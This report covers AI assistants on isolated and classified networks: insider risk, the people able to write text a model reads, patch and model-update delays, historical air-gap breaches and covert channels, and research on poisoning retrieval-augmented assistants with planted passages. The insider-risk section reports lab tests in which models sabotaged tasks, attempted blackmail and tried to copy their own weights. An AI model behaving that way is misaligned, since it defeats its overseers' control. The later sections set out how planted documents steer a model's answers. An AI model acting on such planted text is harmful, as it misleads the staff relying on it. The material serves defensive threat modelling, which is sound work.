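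Nadella also wants companies to avoid relying on a single model for important outcomes or letting a model check its own work. A second model can help, but he warns that a company may end up with one opaque system monitoring another. Using a second model is also harder at a closed site, which may have only one or two approved models and little spare computing power. If both models read the same forged manual, they may also give the same wrong answer.

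His essay is an argument from engineering principles and contains no measurements. Microsoft sells software for managing identities, permissions and logs, so it would gain if companies took his advice. But it also sells the models, and its chief executive's advice to contain them may make them harder to sell.

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, apply the same idea to classified networks. They work at the AI Policy Network and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. US government policy defines an insider threat as someone who uses authorised access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", so malice is not required. A model on a Secret network has authorised access. In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues caution that such tests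 do not show that deployed models will behave this way.

They also find that most US insider-threat policies refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so the programmes that watch for disloyal or careless staff may not cover a model that reads the same files. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), which applies the methods of personnel security to AI, argues that conventional cyber security is necessary against outside attackers but cannot deal with AI systems that are themselves insiders. An air gap does not separate the model from what it could damage, because both are inside it.

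### Counting who can write

An organisation can assess how much this matters to it by building a threat model, a structured account of what could go wrong and who could cause it. *Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) builds one for a company's document assistant by splitting it into components and following the data between them. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works on attacks and defences, treats where a model's data and prompts come from, and what resources it can access, as design choices that affect which threats apply.

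For a closed deployment, the main part of the exercise is listing every source the model reads, everyone who can write to each source, and every action the model can take. The table lists these for an invented version of the supply officer's network.

| What the model reads | Who can write to it | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and settings | Administrators | 12 |
| Stock records and depot reports | Depot staff | 900 |
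| Shared folders | Everyone with an account, including the two groups above | 5,000 |
| Maintenance manuals | Employees of 40 suppliers | 1,200 |
| Messages from allied forces | Allied officers | 800 |
| News articles, which enter through a data diode | Journalists and contributors | 6,000 |

In all, 13,000 people can supply text that the model reads, more than 1,000 for every administrator, so a security review limited to administrators would miss nearly all of these people. About 62% of the 13,000 have no account on the network. The count is also too low, because it leaves out the strangers whose text staff copy into shared folders and the unknown number of people who wrote the model's training data.

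Suppose each of the 12 administrators has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of planting something harmful, whether on purpose, by mistake or through a stolen account, and everyone else is a hundred times less likely to do so. The administrators would then cause an average of 0.012 incidents a year and the other 12,988 people about 0.13, nearly 11 times as many. Administrators can do more damage because they can change the model's permissions or replace the model. If an incident caused by an administrator did about 11 times as much harm as one caused by anyone else, the two groups would pose equal risks. The rates are invented, but the reasoning is the same as in the argument that isolation leaves fewer possible attackers, applied here to the people who can still get text inside the boundary.

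The list of actions shows where to intervene. Suppose the assistant can search documents, email colleagues, place orders and save notes for later conversations. With six sources and four actions, the organisation has 24 pairs to examine, and it should look for those in which people it barely knows could trigger something serious. News articles and orders are one such pair, because a journalist's words should not influence an order for engine parts.

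The organisation could split the assistant in two. One version would place orders but read only its instructions, the stock records and the depot reports, which would cut the number of direct writers from 13,000 to 912. The other would read everything, but its only tool would be search. Officers would have to carry answers between the two themselves, and depot staff could still paste a supplier's text into their reports. The organisation could make this change with existing AI and would only have to decide who may write to what.

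Ward and Harguess add that people inside the organisation can poison a document store in fewer steps. An outsider must study the target, prepare an attack and find a way in, while someone with an account can skip the first five steps of Ward and Harguess's attack sequence and plant the document directly. They count well-meaning employees who upload a compromised file among these insiders. Their risk scores are based on expert judgement, so they show how an attack could proceed but cannot establish how often it happens.

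### Vetted, logged and punishable

Supporters of isolation have a good reply to part of this, which is that the people inside a classified network are not a random sample of the public. Pistillo and colleagues, who want more protection against insiders, note that the US government already judges applicants for clearance against common guidelines, keeps vetting them afterwards and monitors what users do on all classified networks. A person who plants a false document on such a network does so under their own name and may go to prison.

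Biba's report, the founding text on integrity, supports them too. Biba writes in a footnote that someone who can be trusted not to reveal information "is not likely to maliciously modify it", and doubts that a person's trustworthiness can sensibly be divided into two parts. A security clearance should therefore provide some protection against sabotage as well as leaks.

Since attackers often need several attempts, David C suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. Logs of these failures may be especially useful on a closed network, because an insider has to use their own account or steal a colleague's, whereas an outsider attacking a public service can spread the attempts across many anonymous accounts.

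Vetting has still let through some people who did serious damage. Pistillo and colleagues list six, among them Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who gave counterintelligence secrets to a foreign state, and Ana Montes, a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Five of the six took or disclosed secrets, and the sixth, Terry Childs, was a network engineer who locked San Francisco's administrators out of part of the city's network. These cases prove that background checks can fail, but six well-known cases from several decades are too few to estimate how often, and they provide little direct evidence about people who tamper with documents.

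The reply is weakest for imported text. In the invented network, the organisation has vetted 5,000 of the 13,000 writers, and allied governments have presumably vetted another 800. The other 7,200 work for suppliers and news outlets, and no log on the network records what they did before their text arrived. Punishment also does little to deter an employee who unknowingly imports a hostile manual.

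The system of clearances only partly fits the model itself. Pistillo and colleagues propose testing each model for its particular job, monitoring it for as long as it runs and withdrawing its access if it behaves badly. Those are reasonable counterparts to vetting and supervision. Deterrence has no obvious counterpart, since nobody has shown that the threat of losing access would make a model more careful.

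## The case for faster updates and lighter approval

Every check at a boundary takes time, and until it ends the organisation keeps running its old software and model. Some officials and specialists consider that delay itself a risk. When a developer releases a security fix, attackers can compare the new code with the old and find the flaw. An unpatched machine is then easier to attack than it was before the release.

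AI has made such flaws cheaper to find. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to find a serious one in WordPress, the software behind hundreds of millions of websites, with about ten hours and $25 of computing. UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* reports that attackers were exploiting it about an hour and a half after WordPress released the fix. Searchlight Cyber says only that effective attacks began within two days. By either account, an organisation that updates monthly would have been weeks late. This matters to a closed network only as far as attackers can reach its servers.

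### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War, wrote in an AI strategy memorandum on 9 January that the department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old" (Department of War, 2026). He told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release, and to make this a main criterion when buying models. The memorandum makes no exception for classified networks.

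Hegseth also wants quicker approvals. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and the CDAO is to help parts of the department accept each other's approvals. The memorandum claims that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend, but it estimates neither risk. Most of its reasoning is about staying ahead of rival armed forces, and it sets no deadline for security fixes.

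Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, predicts that suppliers will compete on how quickly they update. In July, the Department of War also suspended the second phase of a cyber security certification scheme for contractors while it looked for ways to reduce the burden, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

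In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence act, the United States Congress had already required the defence secretary to weigh the cost of slowing AI development and deployment against the benefits of any extra security requirements for contractors. The clause gives neither priority, and the same section requires a new security framework for AI. The clause also treats speed and security as opposites, although faster patching can improve security.

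The 30-day target is far from current practice. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, writes that official approval to run software on military networks routinely takes three to six months or longer. This is a description of normal practice, not a measured average. Much of that time is spent repeating work. For example, if the Air Force has certified a model that predicts engine faults, the Navy may still test it from scratch for ship turbines.

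Courtney proposes matching the approval to the risk. Chatbots and document summarizers would go through a 72-hour automated check. Logistics and intelligence tools that one service had already certified would get a 15-day review by the next service. Weapons and other safety-critical systems would still need a full assessment.

These tiers depend on what a system is for, which is only part of the risk. The supply officer's assistant might pass the 72-hour check as a document tool even though thousands of people, many outside the network, can write text it reads. An approval scheme that accounted for planted documents would also depend on who those people are and what the assistant can do.

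### How long a fix takes to arrive

Suppose a closed site imports software once a month and then reviews it for three weeks. A developer may release a fix at any point in the month, so the fix waits an average of 15 days for the next import. The review adds 21 days, which brings the average delay to 36 days. A fix that just misses an import takes 51 days.

If developers release 24 serious fixes a year for the site's software, the site is missing about 2.4 of them on average (24 × 36 ÷ 365). The table shows the average for other schedules.

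| Imports | Review | Average delay | Longest delay | Serious fixes missing on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 3 weeks | 36 days | 51 days | 2.4 |
| Weekly | 3 weeks | 24.5 days | 28 days | 1.6 |
| Monthly | 1 week | 22 days | 37 days | 1.4 |
| Weekly | 1 week | 10.5 days | 14 days | 0.7 |
| On demand | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days | 0.1 |

Weekly imports would save more than 11 days without shortening the review. An organisation can therefore get fixes faster by carrying disks across more often, before considering lighter checks. It could also keep an emergency route for urgent fixes and leave everything else on the slower schedule.

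US civilian agencies sometimes have much shorter deadlines. Daily Security Review's *One Zero-Day, 40,000 Servers* reports that they had four days to patch a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing web servers, during an attack that compromised more than 40,000 systems. The closed site's average delay is nine times as long as that deadline.

But the closed site may still be safer. Suppose a connected company installs every fix within one day, and that each site's risk is the same on every unpatched day. The closed site is less safe only if its daily risk is more than 1/36 of the company's. An air-gapped server that accepts no outside requests could easily be below that level. A boundary-scoped server might not be, because an attacker could reach it from an infected staff computer.

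Delaying updates is more dangerous for programs that open imported files, such as virus scanners and document readers. An attacker's file can reach them even across an air gap, so the site should update them first.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI found two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on many web servers. The flaws could let a stranger run programs on a server without logging in. The Hacker News reports that both had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10. PHP's developers had planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October, but details leaked on the 20th and the fixes came out the next day.

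Governments feared that attackers would strike before organisations could patch their systems. Rijo's *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency urged organisations to take unpatched systems offline. The UK's NCSC gave similar advice for cases where temporary protections would take too long, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Put Website Uptime at Risk After Dutch Shutdowns* (2026), and Dutch government bodies shut down some of their sites. No update schedule could have prevented the earliest attempts. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded one four days before the fixes existed.

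The expected wave of break-ins did not follow. In the second week, Sanabria, a security commentator, had seen evidence of successful attacks on decoy servers but none of real breaches. Luitjes (2026) suggests in *I want my Wednesday back* that this was because an attacker had to reach the same server process several times in a row and know exactly which version it was running. Luitjes, a freelance developer who does not specialise in writing attacks, estimated that guessing could take 50,000 attempts of about ten seconds each, or nearly six days of conspicuous traffic against one website.

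A determined attacker could break into an easy target. Deniz (2026) reports in *php2shell* that a contest offered a $2,000 Bitcoin prize to anyone who could get into an unpatched server, and a researcher did so after roughly 19 hours. The rush to patch probably also left attackers with fewer targets, so the lack of breaches does not prove that the warnings were wrong. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

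A closed site with the invented 36-day delay would have installed the October fixes around 26 November, when they were already out of date. PHP's developers had fixed seven more critical flaws on 19 November, and one of these fixes completed an October repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another flaw had become public two days after the October release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), so even the quickest organisations spent about four weeks without a full fix for it. In the meantime, Deniz followed the developers' advice and switched off the affected feature. A closed site could do the same within hours if somebody carried the advice inside.

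For air-gapped networks, the episode supports isolation more than fast patching. Sanabria advised patching public websites first and treating internal devices that run PHP as low risk, provided that untrusted networks could not reach them. An air gap blocked untrusted networks throughout, including the weeks when no complete fix existed. It would not have stopped an insider with a working attack and an account on the network.

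### The cost of older models

A closed site also falls behind when its model ages. Large customers such as the Pentagon can get AI companies to install proprietary models on their classified networks, but many smaller organisations that want to run a model themselves are limited to open-weight models.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and proprietary models by finding the day when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American agency that will not use a Chinese model is therefore limited to open-weight models that are almost three months further behind.

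On this measure, each day spent on approval puts a model one day further behind. Ergo was 175 days behind when Amazon released it. A site that took three to six months to approve it would start with a model roughly nine to twelve months behind. With a 30-day approval, the gap would be just under seven months. Cutting a six-month approval to 30 days would narrow the gap by about five months, more than the difference between the American and Chinese models.

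Other estimates of the gap vary with the kind of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for long tasks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a wider gap in cyber security. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, so public tests may overstate how capable open-weight models are. Raschka adds that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

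Hardware can widen the gap further. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, four times as much as the DeepSeek model that the Bonn hospital tried. A site with one server may have to choose a smaller, weaker model.

An older model is good enough for much office work, such as finding a paragraph in a manual. A newer model matters more when defenders use AI to look for flaws in their own software. If the software is public, they can examine it outside the isolated network with the best available model and bring the results in. They cannot do that with secret code, so a site limited to open-weight models would have to search that code with a weaker tool than attackers may have.

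### Objections to speed

The case for installing security patches urgently does not automatically apply to new models. A patch usually changes a small part of a program to close a known flaw, and testers can check whether it worked. A new model replaces billions of numbers, and nobody can list everything that has changed. It may resist some attacks better than the old one and be more vulnerable to others. The PHP emergency is therefore weak support for Hegseth's 30-day target, which covers models.

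Courtney wants faster approvals but shares part of this worry. The testing manual does not require a simulated attack, so a system can pass the department's performance tests and still be easy for an attacker to fool. Courtney would make simulated attacks compulsory for every AI programme. A thorough one would be difficult to fit into a 72-hour automated check, but approvers could save time elsewhere by accepting tests that another service had already run.

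In *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, an article for Foreign Policy in Focus, Cody (2026) objects to the speed of adoption itself. More users and more connected software bring more passwords, stored files and routes for an attacker to try. Cody worries most that people become careless with a tool that feels like a conversation. He cites research in which people often disclosed more to conversational AI than to other people or in questionnaires, and doubts that training can keep millions of users careful for years.

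Cody acknowledges that the rollout has not yet caused a catastrophic breach. His example of military carelessness, in which enthusiasts posted restricted documents on a video game's forum to win arguments, did not involve AI. His argument also does little to weaken the case for fast patching, since a department could limit who uses AI and still install security fixes within days. It applies more to Hegseth's wider aim of giving three million people access to the newest models.

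### Measuring the delay

Courtney, Raschka, and the reports on PHP and WordPress do not measure how long a security fix takes to reach a closed network. Courtney's three to six months is the time needed to approve a system, Raschka's figures concern the age of models, and the PHP and WordPress reports describe servers on the internet.

An organisation would measure that by recording when the developer released each fix, when the fix crossed the boundary and when the last machine received it. It would count emergency fixes separately, because a good average could hide a slow response to the worst flaws. Import stations and update servers often log these dates already. In his memorandum, Hegseth orders monthly figures on how quickly the department's leading AI projects deploy and update their systems, and the CDAO could add security fixes to those figures.

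The organisation would also need to know how its attackers got in. Faster imports would prevent harm if attackers often used flaws that already had a fix available outside the boundary, but a weekly disk of patches would make little difference if they mostly used stolen accounts or planted documents.

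## How often isolated networks have been breached

Most public knowledge of breached air gaps comes from security companies that find and analyze malware on customers' computers. Some of the rest comes from court cases, official inquiries and leaked documents. These sources show how attackers crossed particular air gaps, but a breach rate is much harder to work out because nobody publishes a list of isolated networks.

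### Seventeen toolkits in 15 years

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware toolkit built to reach air-gapped networks. It found 17 from a 15-year period, four of which became known in the first half of 2020. ESET counted a toolkit only if it had a hidden way to move information between an isolated computer and the attacker without a network connection.

All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to cross the gap. They were designed for spying, although at least one could also carry out sabotage. ESET attributes them all to "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled groups that usually work for governments.

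Most of these attacks start on an internet-connected office computer. The attacker infects it, often with an email attachment, and the malicious program copies itself onto a USB drive when somebody plugs one in. When an employee carries the drive to the isolated network, the program runs there, either by exploiting a flaw in Windows or because the employee opens what looks like a normal file. It hides documents on the drive, and the office computer sends them to the attacker when the drive is plugged in again. In a rarer type of attack, no internet-connected computer is involved, and an accomplice on site seems to have handled the drive.

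About half of the toolkits could only send data out. The rest could also carry commands in, which weakens the earlier argument that attackers cannot refine a planted document by watching its results. They can with a two-way relay, but 20 attempts take nearly five months if the drive makes one round trip a week.

ESET counted toolkits rather than breaches, and a single toolkit may have entered dozens of networks or none. Its definition also leaves out employees who walk out with a disk and viruses that reach an isolated network by accident. For three of the toolkits, ESET had no software to examine and relied only on documents from Vault 7, a collection of CIA hacking files that WikiLeaks began publishing in 2017.

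ESET also has limited visibility into isolated networks. Its products normally report suspicious software back to the company, but a computer behind an air gap cannot send the report. Several toolkits operated for years before anyone exposed them. The known toolkits all target Windows and use USB drives, which may partly reflect what security companies are best placed to notice.

### Stuxnet

The best-known attack across an air gap used Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It damaged machines at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges and kept its control computers off the internet.

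Stuxnet spread on USB drives, among other ways. *Jumping the air gap*, a talk by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz on ESET's study, shows how it misused the file that tells Windows what to do with a newly inserted drive. The file added a second "Open" command to the drive's menu, and choosing that one ran the malware. A later version exploited a flaw to run as soon as somebody viewed the drive's contents.

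Inside the plant, Stuxnet looked for the Siemens software that engineers used to program the controllers. If it found the arrangement of motors it was built to attack, it made the centrifuges spin too fast and later slowed them almost to a stop, while hiding the changes from the operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated from inspectors' records that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

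Nobody has publicly established how Stuxnet first got in. Researchers traced early infections to Iranian companies, some of them contractors, and journalists have reported that a recruited engineer helped. The United States and Israel are suspected of creating Stuxnet but have never acknowledged doing so. The attackers built the whole plan into the program before it crossed the air gap, so it didn't need to receive further commands or send data out. Few attackers could repeat this because it required detailed knowledge of the target plant's machinery.

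### GoldenJackal

ESET described two campaigns by GoldenJackal, an espionage group that it could not link to any country. In 2019 the group targeted air-gapped computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. Between May 2022 and March 2024 it repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country with a new set of tools.

At the embassy, the same program ran on both the isolated computer and an internet-connected one. It probably reached the isolated computer when an employee clicked on malware disguised as a folder. It then recorded the computer's users, software and running programs, and saved the list to the drive. When the drive was plugged back into the connected computer, the program sent the list to the attackers' server, which could send back more programs. Those programs ran when the drive was next plugged into the isolated computer, without anyone clicking on them.

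ESET did not find out how GoldenJackal had infected the connected computers. It found a program on the connected side that took files from drives and sent them out, but it did not see the component that must have copied documents from the isolated computer to the drive. There is strong evidence that GoldenJackal built tools for the embassy's isolated computers and used them there. It is reasonable to infer, though not proven, that the group got secrets out.

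The embassy case also shows that such an attack can stay hidden for years. ESET identified it by working backwards from the later campaign and described the tools publicly in 2024, five years after the attack.

### Ruby Jumper

In December 2025 the US security company Zscaler discovered a campaign it named Ruby Jumper. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) attributes the campaign to APT37, a group backed by North Korea.

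The victim opens a shortcut file, which displays an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article while it installs malware in the background. The malware downloads more programs through Zoho WorkDrive, a cloud storage service that an office firewall might well allow. When somebody plugs in a USB drive, one program hides the files on it and replaces each with a shortcut of the same name, so opening what looks like a familiar document infects the next computer. Another program leaves commands for a particular machine in a folder on the drive disguised as the recycle bin, and collects the results when the drive returns.

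Park shows that these tools can pass commands and documents across an air gap, but does not name a victim organisation or an isolated network that they entered. One file needed to infect more computers was empty when the malware installed it, so the attackers would have had to fill it in later. Ruby Jumper is good evidence that a state-backed group was still working on USB attacks in late 2025, but much weaker evidence that the group breached an isolated network.

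### Infected drives on military networks

A virus can also reach an isolated network without anyone aiming it there. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan’s Army* (2026) relayed a report by the newspaper Nikkei, based on internal army documents, about eight USB drives that the army received during earthquake relief work in 2024. Six carried malware. Staff had connected the infected drives to more than 50 computers, nearly half of which handled classified data such as unit movements. Nikkei linked the malware to a Chinese hacking group.

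The army's official findings, released in September 2026, were less alarming. Personnel had brought in the drives against the rules, and a regional headquarters had then registered them as equipment, according to *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security site. Staff used the drives on systems cut off from the internet and skipped the virus check required for each use. The defence ministry says the malware was an old type that only copied itself. It found no stolen data and no spread to the connected systems, and it has not confirmed a Chinese origin.

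The infection was discovered in February 2025, after a soldier reported a slow computer. By then the drives had been in use for about ten months. Malware designed to steal data covertly might have gone undetected for longer. *Japan launches nationwide USB security review after military malware incident* (Nakanishi, 2026) reports that, in response, the government planned to survey how local authorities across the country use USB drives.

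The United States had a more serious case in 2008, when a program called Agent.BTZ spread from a USB drive through classified and unclassified military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, confirmed it two years later and said the program could have passed data to foreign-controlled servers. The clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon temporarily banned USB drives. Some researchers attribute Agent.BTZ to Turla, a group linked to Russia, but ESET notes that others disagree.

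### Sound, radio and light

Researchers have found many ways for an isolated computer to leak data without a USB drive. *Jumping Air Gaps* (Schneier, 2018) describes how Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University in Israel sent data through fan noise, changes in air temperature and a blinking hard-drive light that a drone filmed from outside a window. The team also got data out of a Faraday cage, an enclosure designed to block radio signals.

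Two newer techniques appeared in 2026. *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a technique that sends data by changing the power supplied to USB devices, such as a charging phone. *New TrojPix technique uses screen pixels to exfiltrate data from air-gapped computers* (SC Media, 2026) describes a technique from Shandong University in China that makes small changes to the picture on a screen so that the video cable gives off a faint radio signal. It reached 8.1 megabits per second in tests, far faster than earlier methods. At that speed, copying the 335-gigabyte model in the earlier weight-theft example would take just under four days. However, the attacker needs a receiver nearby the whole time, and a server in a rack often has no screen attached.

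Both techniques also need malware on the isolated computer first, so they replace only the last step of an attack. In 2021 ESET knew of alleged sightings of such channels but of no publicly analysed attack that used one. That probably still holds, since GoldenJackal and Ruby Jumper both relied on USB drives, and SC Media still contrasts TrojPix with real attacks on air-gapped systems. A silent radio link would be hard to discover afterwards, so the absence of known cases does not rule out secret use.

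For most organisations, securing USB ports is still the priority. ESET recommends removing or disabling ports wherever possible, cleaning every drive before it is connected to the isolated network, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive.

### People who already had access

In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks. Manning had permission to read them and copied many of them onto rewritable discs. The leak involved no malware, and the networks' separation from the internet did not prevent it.

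The Vault 7 files came from an isolated CIA network where the agency developed hacking tools. A court sentenced Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, to 40 years in prison in 2024, mainly for that leak. An internal CIA review had found that staff shared administrator passwords and that the network had no effective controls on removable media. The agency learned of the theft about a year after it happened, when WikiLeaks announced it. The reviewers wrote that if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known.

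Carelessness is probably more common than deliberate leaking. In a notice about the handling of specially designated secrets, Japan's Ministry of Defence (2025) listed lapses that included somebody storing secret material at home, staff using an unapproved computer and an email sent to the wrong recipient. The ministry disciplined or reprimanded 19 people and found no leak to outsiders. The material stored at home had left the protection of the closed network without any attack.

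### Air gaps that inspectors could not find

Some networks that their owners think are isolated are connected to other networks. In 2011 Sean McGurk, who then ran a cyber security centre at the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, assessors had never found an industrial control network fully separated from the company's business network. They found 11 direct connections on average, and as many as 250.

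The figures are old, and companies that agree to an assessment may differ from the rest. McGurk also did not say how many of the owners had believed their networks were separate. But a single forgotten link can be enough for a breach. In January 2003 the Slammer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours, though the reactor was already shut down.

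Attackers can breach a boundary-scoped platform without finding a forgotten network connection. The Straits Times' *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters story based on anonymous sources, reported such a breach in November. One source said the intruders used a software flaw to reach the control plane, from which administrators manage the whole platform. Reuters could not establish who they were or whether they took anything. Kershaw (2026), in *This Week In Security*, adds that another anonymous source called the breach a "minor nuisance" that did not affect classified systems.

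In 2023, Cloud One's leaders had boasted of a "100% success rate" against intruders, but that figure can include only the attempts they noticed. The breach also delayed security fixes because the disruption blocked updates to applications already on the platform.

### Why the rate is unknown

To calculate a breach rate, researchers would need to know how many isolated networks exist and how many breaches nobody has discovered or disclosed. Both numbers greatly affect the result. Suppose 20 breaches became public over 15 years. The table shows the breach rate this would imply under different assumptions, all of them invented.

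| Isolated networks | Share of breaches that become public | Total breaches | Average breaches per 100 networks per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Half | 40 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 400 | 0.3 |
| 500 | Half | 40 | 0.5 |
| 500 | 1 in 20 | 400 | 5 |

The same 20 public cases are consistent with breach rates that differ by a factor of 200. The CIA review and the embassy case suggest that many breaches stay hidden, but neither shows how many.

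The public record does not allow a fair comparison of how often isolated and connected networks are breached. Raw counts are much higher for connected networks. Reuters's Cloud One story mentioned at least six other recently disclosed cyber incidents affecting the US government, compared with 17 toolkits for attacking isolated networks in 15 years. But there are far more connected networks, and security companies can monitor them more easily. Even a comparison limited to equally valuable secrets would be fair only if investigators looked equally hard for breaches on both kinds of network.

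The record partly supports the argument that isolation leaves fewer possible attackers. So far, only skilled groups, most of them probably state-backed, have stolen data remotely across an air gap. However, Manning needed only a disc and a login, and the Japanese infection apparently didn't require anyone to plan an attack.

### AI systems

None of the reports on these breaches mentions an AI system on the isolated network. This is weak evidence that such systems are safe, because most of the breaches happened before language models were common on closed networks.

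Attacks on a model may also be harder to recognise. A planted document that makes an assistant leave a depot out of its answer contains no malware for a scanner to find, and staff could easily mistake the omission for an ordinary error. Such an attack would fall outside ESET's definition, because it needs no channel back to the attacker. The same is true of a compromised model or software package that arrives through an approved import route.

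The older USB methods could become more useful to attackers once a network has an AI assistant. Large models usually run on Linux servers, which none of the 17 toolkits ESET studied attacked, but the staff who use them often have Windows computers. Malware on the supply officer's computer could question the assistant in the officer's name. Most of the two-way toolkits had only a few crude commands, such as stealing files that matched a pattern. An assistant could instead search thousands of documents by meaning and produce a one-page summary that fits easily on a USB drive. The questions would appear in the assistant's log, so somebody who reviewed it might notice them.

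## Whether planted documents can steer a model

Almost all the evidence on whether planted documents can steer a model comes from laboratories. Researchers build a document assistant, add false passages to its document store and count how often its answers change. The first tests, in 2024, found that the false passages worked nearly every time. Later tests under more realistic conditions found weaker effects at first, and then found stronger attacks.

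### How the search picks its passages

When a document enters the store, software splits it into short passages. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses passages of 128 tokens, roughly 100 words, because that length gave accurate answers in its tests. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that reflects its meaning.

When somebody asks a question, the embedding model turns that into a vector too, and the search scores every passage against it. A common score is the dot product:

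*S* = *q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ

The *q*s are the question's numbers and the *p*s are the passage's. Suppose each vector had only two numbers and the supply officer's question about an engine part became (0.8, 0.6). A depot report at (0.9, 0.4) would score 0.72 + 0.24 = 0.96, and a canteen menu at (−0.2, 0.9) would score −0.16 + 0.54 = 0.38. The system sorts the passages by score and copies the best few, often five, into the model's input along with the question.

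Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate passage and re-sorts the passages. In the tests Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, the search fetched 100 candidates and the reranker chose five.

The scores measure what a passage is about. They contain no information about whether it is true or who wrote it.

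### The two conditions for a planted passage

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) were the first to work out what a false passage must do, in *PoisonedRAG*. The search must pick it for the attacker's target question, and once in the input, it must make the model give the attacker's answer.

Planted documents that meet only one condition rarely work. When Zou and colleagues planted copies of the question itself, the search returned them every time, but the model gave the false answer to only 3% of questions. When they planted text optimised to control the model without resembling the question, the search did not return it, and the success rate was 2%.

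Each planted document joined two pieces of text. The first was the question, word for word, which is as similar to the question as any text can be. The second was about 30 words of confident false prose written by GPT-4. For example, a short invented news item about Tim Cook's move from Apple was meant to make the assistant name him as the head of OpenAI.

PoisonedRAG tested 100 questions from each of three public question sets, whose stores held 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million passages, and planted five passages for each question. It assumed an attacker who could neither read the store nor query the assistant. With Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the assistant gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions. Without the attack, it answered between 70% and 83% correctly.

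The attack succeeded less often against an agent that could search several times before answering, at rates of 72%, 58% and 52%. An agent writes its own search terms, which probably match the attacker's copy of the question less closely.

### Why a large store gives little protection

Zou and colleagues repeated the test on 21 million passages from Wikipedia. With five planted passages, the attack still succeeded for at least 94% of questions.

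The size of the store matters little because a planted passage competes only with others on the same subject. Suppose the supply officer's network holds 20 million passages, and the five that best match a question about a pump's pressure limit score 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. A planted passage that scores 0.80 ranks second and displaces the one that scored 0.71. Adding another 20 million passages about payroll would not change that ranking.

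An attacker targeting 200 such questions with one passage each would plant 200 passages, or 0.001% of the store. If the search picked 90% of them and the model adopted the false answer from 60% of those, the attacker would change 200 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 108 answers. These rates are invented, but the example shows why the share of false material in a store is a poor guide to the risk, and why the number of planted passages per question matters more.

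*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) describes a newer attack that does not need to copy the question. It hides false text in a fluent document on the same topic. In a test on a sample drawn from 21 million passages, with about one planted passage in every 6,250, the search returned planted text in its top ten results 74.2% of the time. That figure covers only the first condition. The model might still ignore what the search found.

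### Attacks with a single document

Five planted passages can fill all five places in the model's input, leaving no correct passage to contradict them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that the 2024 attack works only when false passages outnumber correct ones among the passages the search retrieves. This limit matters for closed networks, where an attacker may have only one chance to get a file across the boundary.

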